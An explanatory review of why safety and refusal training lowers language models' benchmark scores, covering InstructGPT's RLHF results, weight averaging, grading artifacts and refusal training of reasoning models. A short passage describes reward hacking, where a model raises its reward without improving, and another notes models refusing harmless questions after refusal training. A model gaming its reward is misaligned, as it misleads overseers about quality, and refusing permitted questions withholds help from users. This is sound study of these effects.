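# Where capability losses from safety and compliance training come from

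## What can be lost, and four possible causes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing writing, then train it again to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and write in whatever format another program needs. This second round makes the model usable, but sometimes unintentionally lowers its scores on tests of reading, mathematics or reasoning. Researchers call this drop the alignment tax.

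Safety and compliance training sometimes makes a model less capable. Scores also fall for other reasons, and each cause needs a different fix.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. When given a question, it may answer and then continue with whatever tends to follow such a sentence on the web. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, completed a line about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with unrelated facts and fragments of website text.

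The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it to produce responses that people would rate highly. The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Hired contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts for SFT, and ranked between four and nine responses to each of another 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The difference between the numbers for two responses represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Finally, the language model responded to 31,000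 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights (the numbers inside the network that training changes) to make high-scoring responses more probable.

Refusal training uses existing algorithms to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Developers either run SFT on examples of refusals or use a preference method in which the refusal counts as the better response.

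Format enforcement requires a model to write its output in a fixed structure that other software can read, such as JSON. A developer can ask for the structure in the prompt, train the model to produce it, or use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. Constrained decoding does not change the model's weights, so if it lowers the model's score, the cause cannot be forgotten knowledge.

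### Cannot, will not, or got no credit

A model may score lower after one of these steps because it can no longer do the task, because it can but declines, or because the grader fails to recognize a correct answer.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this mental vocabulary. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the behaviour comes on a given occasion. A capability loss is then a drop in what a model can do under the best available prompting and scoring.

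Loss of willingness is the easier of the other two to spot, since refusals are usually obvious. Many benchmarks still count refusals as errors, which is why raw scores understated the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026).

A model can lose a lot of credit in ways the final score doesn't show. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a test whose grader looked for the final answer inside a particular marker. For Gemma-3-4B-It, a small Google model, the grader found no answer in 97.99% of Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of English ones. A better extraction procedure brought the failure rate below 15% for every model. The researchers had deliberately counted the failures as errors because following the instruction in Korean is partly a language skill. That choice is defensible as long as the score isn't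 treated as a measure of knowledge.

"Cannot" also covers two cases, since a model may have lost the knowledge or may still have it but fail to use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half recovered to 96%, even after all the training on the new people, so the facts were still in the weights.

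In a follow-up, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that, with one arrangement of the data, recall of old facts collapsed, partly returned while the model was still training on new facts alone, and then eroded for good. A single accuracy measurement therefore cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. Both are capability losses for someone who can only prompt the model, but hidden knowledge is much easier to recover for someone who can retrain it.

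### The tax as a subtraction

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the alignment tax as

tax = score before alignment training − score after it,

with both scores on the same general tests. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference, averaged over several benchmarks that the alignment data does not cover. A positive number means a loss. The average can mislead: ten points down in translation and ten points up in mathematics come to a tax of zero.

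The formula can give a positive or a negative result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax, which it calls the "safety tax", as a sacrifice of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that there is always a loss, and there is evidence against that. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a test of knowledge about real populations, the instruction-tuned model matched or beat its base model in every family tested. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning mix with alignment-focused data. The resulting model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the comparison model scored 71.5%.

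That comparison model had received the same amount of training computation without the alignment data, and was not an earlier version of the same model. The experiment therefore measures the capability lost to the alignment data, not to the whole training run. Sun and colleagues likewise define their tax relative to a pre-trained model but run their experiments on models that had already been through instruction training. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different quantities the same name.

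The subtraction also assumes that both models face the same prompt, the same method of extracting answers and the same token limit. Even these are not quite enough. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared the two versions of Llama3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. With no worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model trailed its base model by 32.7 points. With eight worked examples it trailed by 3.9. Each comparison gave both models the same kind of prompt. What changed was how well the prompt suited the tuned model, so most of the larger gap cannot be a loss of ability. (The study also sampled answers from base and tuned models by different methods, so even the smaller gap is not a clean measure of what tuning did.)

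A shared token limit has the same weakness. If training makes a model's answers longer, an unchanged limit cuts off more of them.

### Four causes and how to recognise them

An evaluation artifact is a change in score that comes from how a test elicits, extracts or counts answers. Rescoring the stored answers properly removes the artifact if the fault is in extraction or counting, but if the prompt is at fault, someone has to run the test again. Munjal and colleagues rescored answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on a mathematics benchmark called Math-500. With the standard grader, the tuned model scored 78.0% and its base model 88.8%, a gap of 10.8 points. With a grader that checks mathematical equivalence, they scored 84.4% and 85.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. The standard grader had scored the tuned model too low and the base model too high.

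Distribution shift is the gap between the responses a model is trained on and those it would write itself. A wider gap means training moves the model further from its earlier behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the new task. KL divergence measures this movement. It compares how probable a piece of text is under the new model and under the old one, and averages the natural logarithm of that ratio (new over old) across many samples generated by the new model. It is zero when the models are identical. If the old model answered yes or no with equal probability and the new one says yes 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage the model from drifting away from its starting point.

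Lambert reports a result by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that links KL divergence to forgetting, meaning failure on things the model used to get right. KL divergence measured only on prompts from the new task tracked the loss of performance on old tasks very closely (an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On-policy data, meaning responses the model generated during training, kept the divergence small. Such responses already have a fair probability under the model, so learning from them requires only small changes. This suggests a test for whether the training responses caused a loss, which is to keep the same questions, replace the responses with ones that resemble the model's own, and see whether the loss shrinks. The new responses should be about as accurate as the old ones, because otherwise the difference in accuracy could also explain the result.

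Capacity competition means that two demands draw on one limited resource. The term covers two different situations, one of which concerns the model's weights. In Sun and colleagues' geometric description, training moves the weights by a small step Δθ, which changes the error on general tasks by roughly g·Δθ, where g is the gradient, the direction in which that error rises fastest. A safety update that points partly along g therefore reduces general ability, while one perpendicular to g leaves it intact to a first approximation. This kind of loss should be smaller in a larger model, which should have more room to meet both demands, and when training adds fewer new demands, since fewer of them should conflict with general ability.

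The other situation arises within one response, with the weights unchanged. A model does a limited amount of computation per token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that the standard architecture cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and experiments in which the same model fails a problem on a short token budget and solves it on a longer one. If a response must also satisfy a format or check a policy, less computation is left for the problem. Researchers can test for this without training by raising the token limit or dropping the extra demand and asking again.

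Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. It shows up as reward that rises while accuracy falls. Lambert writes that real quality usually improves with the reward for a while, peaks and then declines. In one experiment he recounts, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) insists that a diagnosis needs an independent measure of the target as well as the reward, which seems right. In any practical test, I would also require the two measures to cover the same answers, because a chatbot whose reward rises on conversation while its translation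 gets worse may be forgetting how to translate rather than hacking the reward.

The causes can combine, and two of them overlap because distribution shift describes what drives the change in the weights, while competition in the weights describes why that change does damage. This is one reason a successful remedy is evidence about a cause but not proof. Sun and colleagues remove from each safety update the part that lies along the general-task gradients. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the average gain across a mix of safety and general tests from 33.98% to 42.74%. We would expect this result if competition in the weights were the cause, but removing part of each update may also change the model less overall, which would help if distribution shift were the cause. Sun and colleagues also say that data curation, badly specified objectives, refusal calibration and benchmark sensitivity can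 contribute to the tax.

### Sorting ten missing points

A hypothetical model answers 80% of 1,000 mathematics questions correctly before alignment training and 70% after it. In this example, every check below is also run on the earlier version, which scores 80% each time.

1. Regrade the stored answers by hand. The score rises to 73%, so three points were an evaluation artifact.
2. Find the refusals and reword those questions until the model answers. The score rises to 75%, so two points were unwillingness.
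3. Double the token limit. The score rises to 77%, which suggests competition within the response.
4. Repeat the training with responses the model wrote itself. The score rises to 79%, which suggests distribution shift.
5. For the last point, look for higher reward on answers that turned wrong (reward hacking), then repeat the training on a larger model to see whether the loss vanishes (competition in the weights).

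How the loss is split among the four causes depends partly on the order of the checks. An answer can be both cut short and unreadable to the grader, in which case fixing only one problem doesn't recover it. The fourth check also produces a new model, which may refuse more or less often, so it needs the first three checks again. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score of 70% by a point or more, so the last point of the loss may be due to chance.

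## InstructGPT: reading and translation scores after human feedback

InstructGPT, which made RLHF standard, is also the best-documented early case of an alignment tax. OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had made GPT-3 worse on several public tests.

Four tests stood out. SQuAD consists of questions about a paragraph, including some that the paragraph does not answer. DROP questions require counting or comparison, such as finding the second-largest age group in a census passage. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of a short scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. The fourth test is translation from French into English. The researchers ran each test with only an instruction (zero-shot) and again with solved examples in the prompt (few-shot). The few-shot prompts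 used four example passages for SQuAD and DROP and fifteen examples for the other two tests.

Each table cell gives three scores, for GPT-3, GPT-3 after plain RLHF, and GPT-3 after a modified RLHF that mixes in some of GPT-3's original training text. SQuAD and DROP scores measure word overlap with a reference answer (F1). Translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation (BLEU), and HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers.

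| Test | 1.3 billion weights | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, few-shot | 58.9 / 48.1 / 58.3 | 62.3 / 52.3 / 63.8 | 69.8 / 52.0 / 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 25.4 / 21.6 / 23.9 | 30.1 / 27.1 / 29.4 | 35.3 / 27.8 / 33.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 31.4 / 21.7 / 27.7 | 35.5 / 30.0 / 33.6 | 39.9 / 26.6 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 55.0 / 53.0 / 55.9 | 67.7 / 67.1 / 69.4 | 79.1 / 75.9 / 82.0 |
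| SQuAD, zero-shot | 52.0 / 45.4 / 45.5 | 58.7 / 47.4 / 47.2 | 64.3 / 43.7 / 59.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 17.7 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 20.0 / 12.3 / 10.6 | 27.5 / 13.1 / 15.2 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 30.7 / 19.9 / 25.8 | 35.0 / 25.2 / 30.4 | 38.9 / 24.2 / 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 54.9 / 50.7 / 55.2 | 67.3 / 64.6 / 69.0 | 78.1 / 74.3 / 80.7 |

Plain RLHF lowered the score in all 24 comparisons. With examples in the prompt, the largest model lost the most on every test: 17.8 points on SQuAD, 13.4 on translation, 7.5 on DROP and 3.2 on HellaSwag. This counts against competition in the weights as the explanation, since a larger model should then lose less. Anthropic's researchers reported the opposite pattern in their own models the same year. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because all three models learned from the same 6-billion-weight reward model and the researchers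 were able to try only two learning rates on the largest one.

Scores on some other tests rose or stayed the same. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion, the largest model's score with examples in the prompt rose from 61.4% to 71.1%. Its score for classifying film reviews as positive or negative stayed at 94.4%.

OpenAI also tested models trained with SFT alone, which gives a rough idea of which training stage caused the losses. At the largest size, with examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 65.9 on SQuAD, 35.9 on DROP, 35.1 on translation and 74.1 on HellaSwag. By this measure, reinforcement learning caused most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and all of it on DROP, while SFT caused the loss on HellaSwag. At 1.3 billion weights, however, SFT alone lowered the SQuAD score to 46.6, slightly below the RLHF model's. The comparison is rough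 because RLHF started from different models, which had made two passes over the example responses instead of 16 and had 10% pretraining text mixed into their training data.

### The training objective

During RLHF, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

E means an average over many samples. In the first average, x is a customer's prompt, y is a response written by the model in training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. Training on this term alone would allow reward hacking.

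The second term is the KL penalty. π_RL(y|x) is the probability the model being trained gives to the response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. If training doubles the probability of each of the 50 tokens in a response, the logarithm of the ratio is 50 × 0.693, or about 34.7, and at OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02 the penalty is about 0.69. A difference of 0.69 in reward corresponds to two-to-one odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, so the penalty cancels out a preference of that strength.

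The last term is the pretraining mix. z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and the term grows when the model gives that passage a higher probability. In effect, the model keeps training on text prediction while it learns the new task. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every response, which doubled the training time. Setting γ to zero gives plain RLHF.

The KL penalty and the pretraining mix both limited how much training changed the model, but on different text. The penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts. More than 96% of OpenAI's prompt data was in English, so few responses could trigger a penalty for damage to the model's French. The pretraining passages came from a broad sample of the internet, which covers far more of what GPT-3 had learned.

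### Old text worked better than a stronger penalty

Ouyang and colleagues' best evidence about the cause comes from varying the two coefficients separately on the 1.3-billion-weight model. With γ at 20 or more, the losses on SQuAD and DROP disappeared, while the reward fell a little and contractors' ratings of the responses barely changed. When the researchers set γ to zero and raised β to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the reward dropped sharply and neither the SQuAD nor the DROP score fully recovered. Measuring the penalty from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

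Practice on the old data protected the model's behaviour outside customers' prompts, but keeping the model close to its old behaviour on those prompts did not. That fits distribution shift, in which the model trained on a narrow range of text and its behaviour on other text drifted. It fits competition in the weights about as well, since training on pretraining passages would also counteract any update that damaged text prediction. The experiment also doesn't show what the model had lost. Pretraining text gives practice both in understanding French and in continuing a pattern, such as a list of questions with one-word answers, so a model that had only stopped giving one-word answers might recover its score in the same way.

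Adding pretraining text did not fully reverse the losses. With examples in the prompt, the largest model recovered everything it had lost on SQuAD and ended above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it remained 1.9 points below GPT-3 on DROP and 3.2 below on translation. Without examples, it regained only about 2 of the 14 points it had lost on DROP, and the two smaller models regained essentially nothing on either SQuAD or DROP. The usual summary, that pretraining text reversed most of the losses, is therefore true mainly for prompts with examples.

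When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, still mixing in pretraining data, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The pretraining data seems to have slowed the loss rather than prevented it.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

OpenAI could mix in GPT-3's training data because it owned that data. Most people who fine-tune someone else's model cannot do this, so a remedy that needs only the model's weights would be more widely useful.

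In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for such a tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first taught it to follow instructions using shared chatbot conversations, then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round of their main method, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling. Common-sense scores rose for a while before they fell too. The reward measured only conversation, so the declines are more likely due to forgetting than to reward hacking.

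The remedy that did best was simple. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before RLHF and θ for all the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that someone can choose after training has finished. Lin and colleagues compared this with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and training the model to imitate its earlier self. For a given reward, averaging kept more of the benchmark performance than nearly all of them. In separate runs with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used, it also beat KL penalties of several strengths.

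Averaging did better than OpenAI's own remedy, mixing pretraining data back in, on common sense and translation, but worse on reading. The researchers could test that remedy on OpenLLaMA because its pretraining data is public, and they used up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. They suggest that the replayed text, well under 1% of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, may have contained too little of what some abilities need.

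Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to offer an explanation for why averaging two models' weights can produce a working model, and even a good compromise between the two. Suppose each model relies on n features, n₀ of which they share, and each feature fails with some fixed probability. If the models do similar tasks, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with 2n²/(n + n₀) features. For two models with 20 features each, that comes to 40 features if they share none, about 27 if they share ten, and 20 if they share them all. Averaging helps because different features are less likely to fail together. It brings no gain if the tasks have nothing in common.

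A large language model is much more complicated than this classifier, but the researchers could still test a prediction of the theory. The early layers of a network tend to represent basic things such as word meanings, which both conversation and translation need, so averaging should help most there. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers and kept the RLHF weights in the rest, both the reward and the benchmark scores went up. Averaging probably works partly because it leaves the model closer to where it started, but early stopping and penalties on weight changes do the same, and they did worse.

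The researchers then chose a separate α for each of three blocks of layers and applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a larger chat model. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate in a comparison judged by GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and the researchers say the method does not eliminate the tax. They recommend an α of 0.2, at which they found no loss of alignment. This is surprising because, as the formula is written, an α of 0.2 gives the RLHF weights only a fifth of the mixture.

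In a later study, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) averaged each of three 7-billion-weight models with its own earlier version and concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 severely worse. OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount.

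Harmon and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier successes because they merged only two versions of each model and because those versions had drifted unusually far apart. The number of versions can't explain the disagreement with Lin and colleagues, who also merged two. Drift is a more plausible explanation. The 2023 experiments averaged across a single stage of preference training, while Qwen2.5-Coder had gone through extensive further training on code and OpenThinker3 through large-scale training on reasoning. Averaging works only if the weights between two good models also make a good model, which becomes less likely as the two move apart. On this evidence, averaging is worth trying after a short alignment run, but there is little reason to expect it to help after a long one.

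### How much of the drop was scoring?

Two of OpenAI's four tests, SQuAD and DROP, use F1, a measure that penalises full sentences, so a lower score on them does not necessarily mean less ability. F1 compares the words of a reply with the words of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

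Suppose the question is when a company was founded and the reference answer is "1998". The reply "1998" gets an F1 of 1. The reply "It was founded in 1998" is also correct, but only one of its five words matches the reference, so its precision is 1/5. Its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or about 0.33, which is a loss of two-thirds of the credit.

RLHF teaches a model to write the way people like, and people often like full sentences. If the largest model had switched from bare answers to full sentences on about 27% of SQuAD questions, that alone would account for its 17.8-point drop. Other scoring rules could also have hurt it. The SQuAD prompt included an instruction to reply "Not in background" when the paragraph did not contain the answer, and a polite paraphrase would earn little or no credit. The researchers also cut every reply at the first line break, so a model that wrote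 an introductory line before its translation would have lost the translation.

Studies of similar models show that the effect can be very large. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave 301 trivia questions to text-davinci-003, a later model in the InstructGPT line. Its average F1 was 27.5 out of 100, but human judges found 71.4% of its answers correct. Adding 64 solved examples to the prompt raised F1 by 23 points but raised the share judged correct by only 4.4 points, so the examples mostly changed how the model phrased its answers.

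*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) is closer to SQuAD because its models had passages to read. People checked 1,200 answers from four models and judged 961 correct. The median F1 of those correct answers was 0.33, the same as for the sentence about 1998. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 trailed a much smaller specialised model by 38 points of F1 but led it by 3.5 points on recall, which does not penalise extra words.

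OpenAI's results also suggest that the phrasing of answers contributed to the lower scores. Without examples in the prompt, the largest SFT model trailed GPT-3 on DROP by 11.7 points, but with four solved passages it was slightly ahead. Four examples are unlikely to restore a lost ability to reason about a passage, but they could easily teach a model to keep its answers short. For the RLHF model, the same examples cut the gap from 14.5 points to 7.5.

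Examples in the prompt helped much less on SQuAD and translation, where the RLHF model's gap narrowed only from 20.6 to 17.8 points and from 14.8 to 13.4 respectively. HellaSwag is stronger evidence that something besides phrasing had changed, because the model writes no answer. It is scored on the probabilities it assigns to four continuations, so long-windedness could not have lowered its score. The largest model dropped only three or four points, but with about 10,000 questions that is too large to be chance. On a small test of what pronouns refer to, where the grader accepted a longer reply if it contained the right name, the largest model's score with examples fell from 79.8% to 65.4%. That is a difference of 15 questions out of 104, so it deserves less weight.

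Newer models show a similar gap between base and tuned versions. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a system built on a base model beat one built on its instruction-tuned counterpart by 0.116 in F1 (on a 0 to 1 scale) and did better on every type of fact tested. Prompting also differed, since the base model completed text while the tuned one answered through a chat interface. The comparison therefore shows that the tuned model produced fewer of the facts, but not that training had erased them.

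Nobody appears to have measured how much of InstructGPT's original drop came from the way answers were scored. Kamalloo and colleagues did not test the base GPT-3, whose scores human judges would also have raised, so their figures cannot be subtracted from OpenAI's. The measurement should be possible, because Ouyang and colleagues released their models' written answers to these tests. Someone could grade the answers from GPT-3 and the RLHF model by meaning and see how much of the 17.8-point gap on SQuAD remained.

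## Refusal training that halved the accuracy of reasoning models

OpenAI's models scored lower on reading and translation after reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Three years later, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology caused much larger losses with 1,000 examples and about ten minutes of training. They taught reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, to refuse harmful requests, and called the resulting drop in reasoning accuracy the safety tax.

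### A thousand harmful requests

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. To make it, its developers had trained Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on examples of long reasoning. That training raised average accuracy on three hard tests from 40.8% to 63.4%. It also undid much of the earlier safety training, raising the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%.

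To restore the refusals, Huang and colleagues used SFT to train all of the model's weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, making five passes through the data. They did this twice from the same starting point. One run used DirectRefusal, a dataset they built themselves, in which the thinking before every refusal is the same short sentence. The other used part of SafeChain, another group's dataset, which has several paragraphs of reasoning before each refusal.

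They measured reasoning on AIME24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), GPQA (198 questions) and Math-500. To measure safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had a second model judge the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | Math-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
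| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal training almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than learning to reason had raised it. On AIME24, correct answers fell from 12 to 4, which is a small number to judge by, but the drop from 458 to 244 on Math-500 is far too large to be chance. On GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, the model fell from 34 points above that level to 10 points above it.

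Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 15.2 points and that of LIMO-32B by 14.6. SafeChain lowered their accuracy by 1.0 and 8.1 points, respectively. LIMO-32B's share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5% after SafeChain, so a model can lose accuracy without becoming safer.

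### How short refusals could cut thinking short

In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought reads "I should not answer this question!" and a polite refusal follows. In a SafeChain example, someone asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The chain of thought covers why a person would want them, the law, the possible harm, and how to reply courteously, and then the refusal begins.

SFT makes each token of the example responses more probable. The most predictable part of every DirectRefusal response is its opening, which is six words followed by the marker that ends the model's thinking. Over five passes through the data, the model is trained on this opening 5,000 times. Neither dataset, as Huang and colleagues used it, contains a harmless question, so nothing in the training discourages the model from opening its response to an algebra problem in the same way. If the model does open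 that way, it has to solve the problem with very little written working. If this explanation is right, SafeChain reduces accuracy less because it preserves the model's long thinking.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a habit. After training on DirectRefusal, a smaller model often fell back on the fixed sentence when it met harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Its responses to Math-500 problems also shared few words with the original model's, which the researchers attribute to the same memorised phrases.

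The loss of long chains of thought can't easily explain the whole drop. Qwen-32B-Instruct, which never had them, scored 40.8%, while s1.1-32B scored 32.5% after DirectRefusal. If the training had only stopped the model from thinking, its score should have fallen to about that of Qwen-32B-Instruct. It might have fallen further if reasoning training had moved all the working into the chain of thought and left the model less able to work through steps in its answer. Refusals may also account for some of the lost accuracy.

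Shorter thinking doesn't always reduce accuracy either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making words such as "wait" and "hmm" less probable in the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model shortened its responses to Math-500 problems by about 1,000 tokens, with almost no change in accuracy. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a model trained to think less than Qwen3.5-9B. Of the thinking it saved, 86% came after the answer was already fixed. The thinking before that point shrank by only 12%, from 5,137 tokens to 4,538. A one-sentence chain of thought would remove the earlier thinking as well. Even Concise-9B solved fewer problems than Qwen3.5-9B when both could use up to 80,000 tokens.

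An experiment in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the explanation. Lee and colleagues trained each model on refusals it had written itself, with reasoning, and on its own answers to harmless prompts. In a second version, they deleted the reasoning from the refusals only. Qwen3-4B averaged 77.2% on four reasoning tests after the first version and 57.8% after the second. The refusals were in the model's own words both times, so removing the reasoning can seriously reduce accuracy by itself. The difference was much smaller for other models, at about 3.5 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and 2 points for Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the chain of thought, but they say the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism.

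Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report how long models think about mathematics before and after refusal training. The nearest figures come from *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which describes a penalty for keeping models safe while they learn to reason. With the penalty, the share of responses containing extended thinking fell from 60% to 18% in a 7-billion-weight model but rose from 46% to 100% in a 3-billion-weight one, so safety training evidently doesn't always shorten thinking. However, these figures come from a test of harmful answers, and a model could think less about dangerous requests without thinking less about mathematics.

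A more direct test would be to take a model trained on DirectRefusal, write the first few lines of an ordinary solution into its chain of thought, and let it continue. If its accuracy recovered, the model still had the ability and had only stopped using it.

### Refusals in the model's own words

After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because SafeChain's refusals came from a larger model in the same DeepSeek-R1 family, so they resembled what the smaller model would write itself. This distribution shift explanation also fits the modest effect on safety, where harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, since the model had little to learn from familiar text, good or bad. But this is one model and one test, and the three reasoning models differed in more than their family.

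Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, rewrite each thought and refusal in DirectRefusal in its own words. They kept the original wherever the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or included comments on the rewriting task. Then they trained one copy of the model on the original refusals and another on the rewritten ones, with the same settings. MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge. The last column gives the average share of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts.

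| Model | GPQA | Math-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 19.2 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 40.2 | 82.8 |
| s1.1-7B | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B after original refusals | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| s1.1-7B after rewritten refusals | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |

Rewriting the responses prevented 30.2 points of the 39.3-point accuracy loss and lowered safety by about three points. The requests and the decision to refuse stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the wording of the responses caused much of the loss.

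The rewritten refusals also count against short thinking as the full explanation. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, the rewritten thought is still a single sentence, "For safety, I must not answer this question," yet training on such refusals left most of the model's mathematical ability intact. However, the original thought was identical in all 1,000 examples, while the rewritten ones probably vary, and a model may learn to open any response with a sentence that never changes in training. Training on varied paraphrases written by an unrelated model would show how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from familiarity.

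Rewriting helped less with two other datasets that Xie and colleagues tried. STAR-1's refusals contain long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 about written safety policies, and R1-ACT's examples follow a fixed three-step assessment of harm. The original STAR-1 lowered the average to 40.7% and the rewritten version lowered it to 44.1%, so rewriting prevented only a fifth of the loss. With R1-ACT, the average was 21.1% for the original and 42.3% for the rewritten version. The printed STAR-1 example suggests that the gain there was so small because a model asked to restate a text does not necessarily write it the way it reasons. The original thought begins "Okay, so the user is asking", in the rambling manner of a reasoning model, while the rewrite is a tidy summary with labels such as "Safety Decision".

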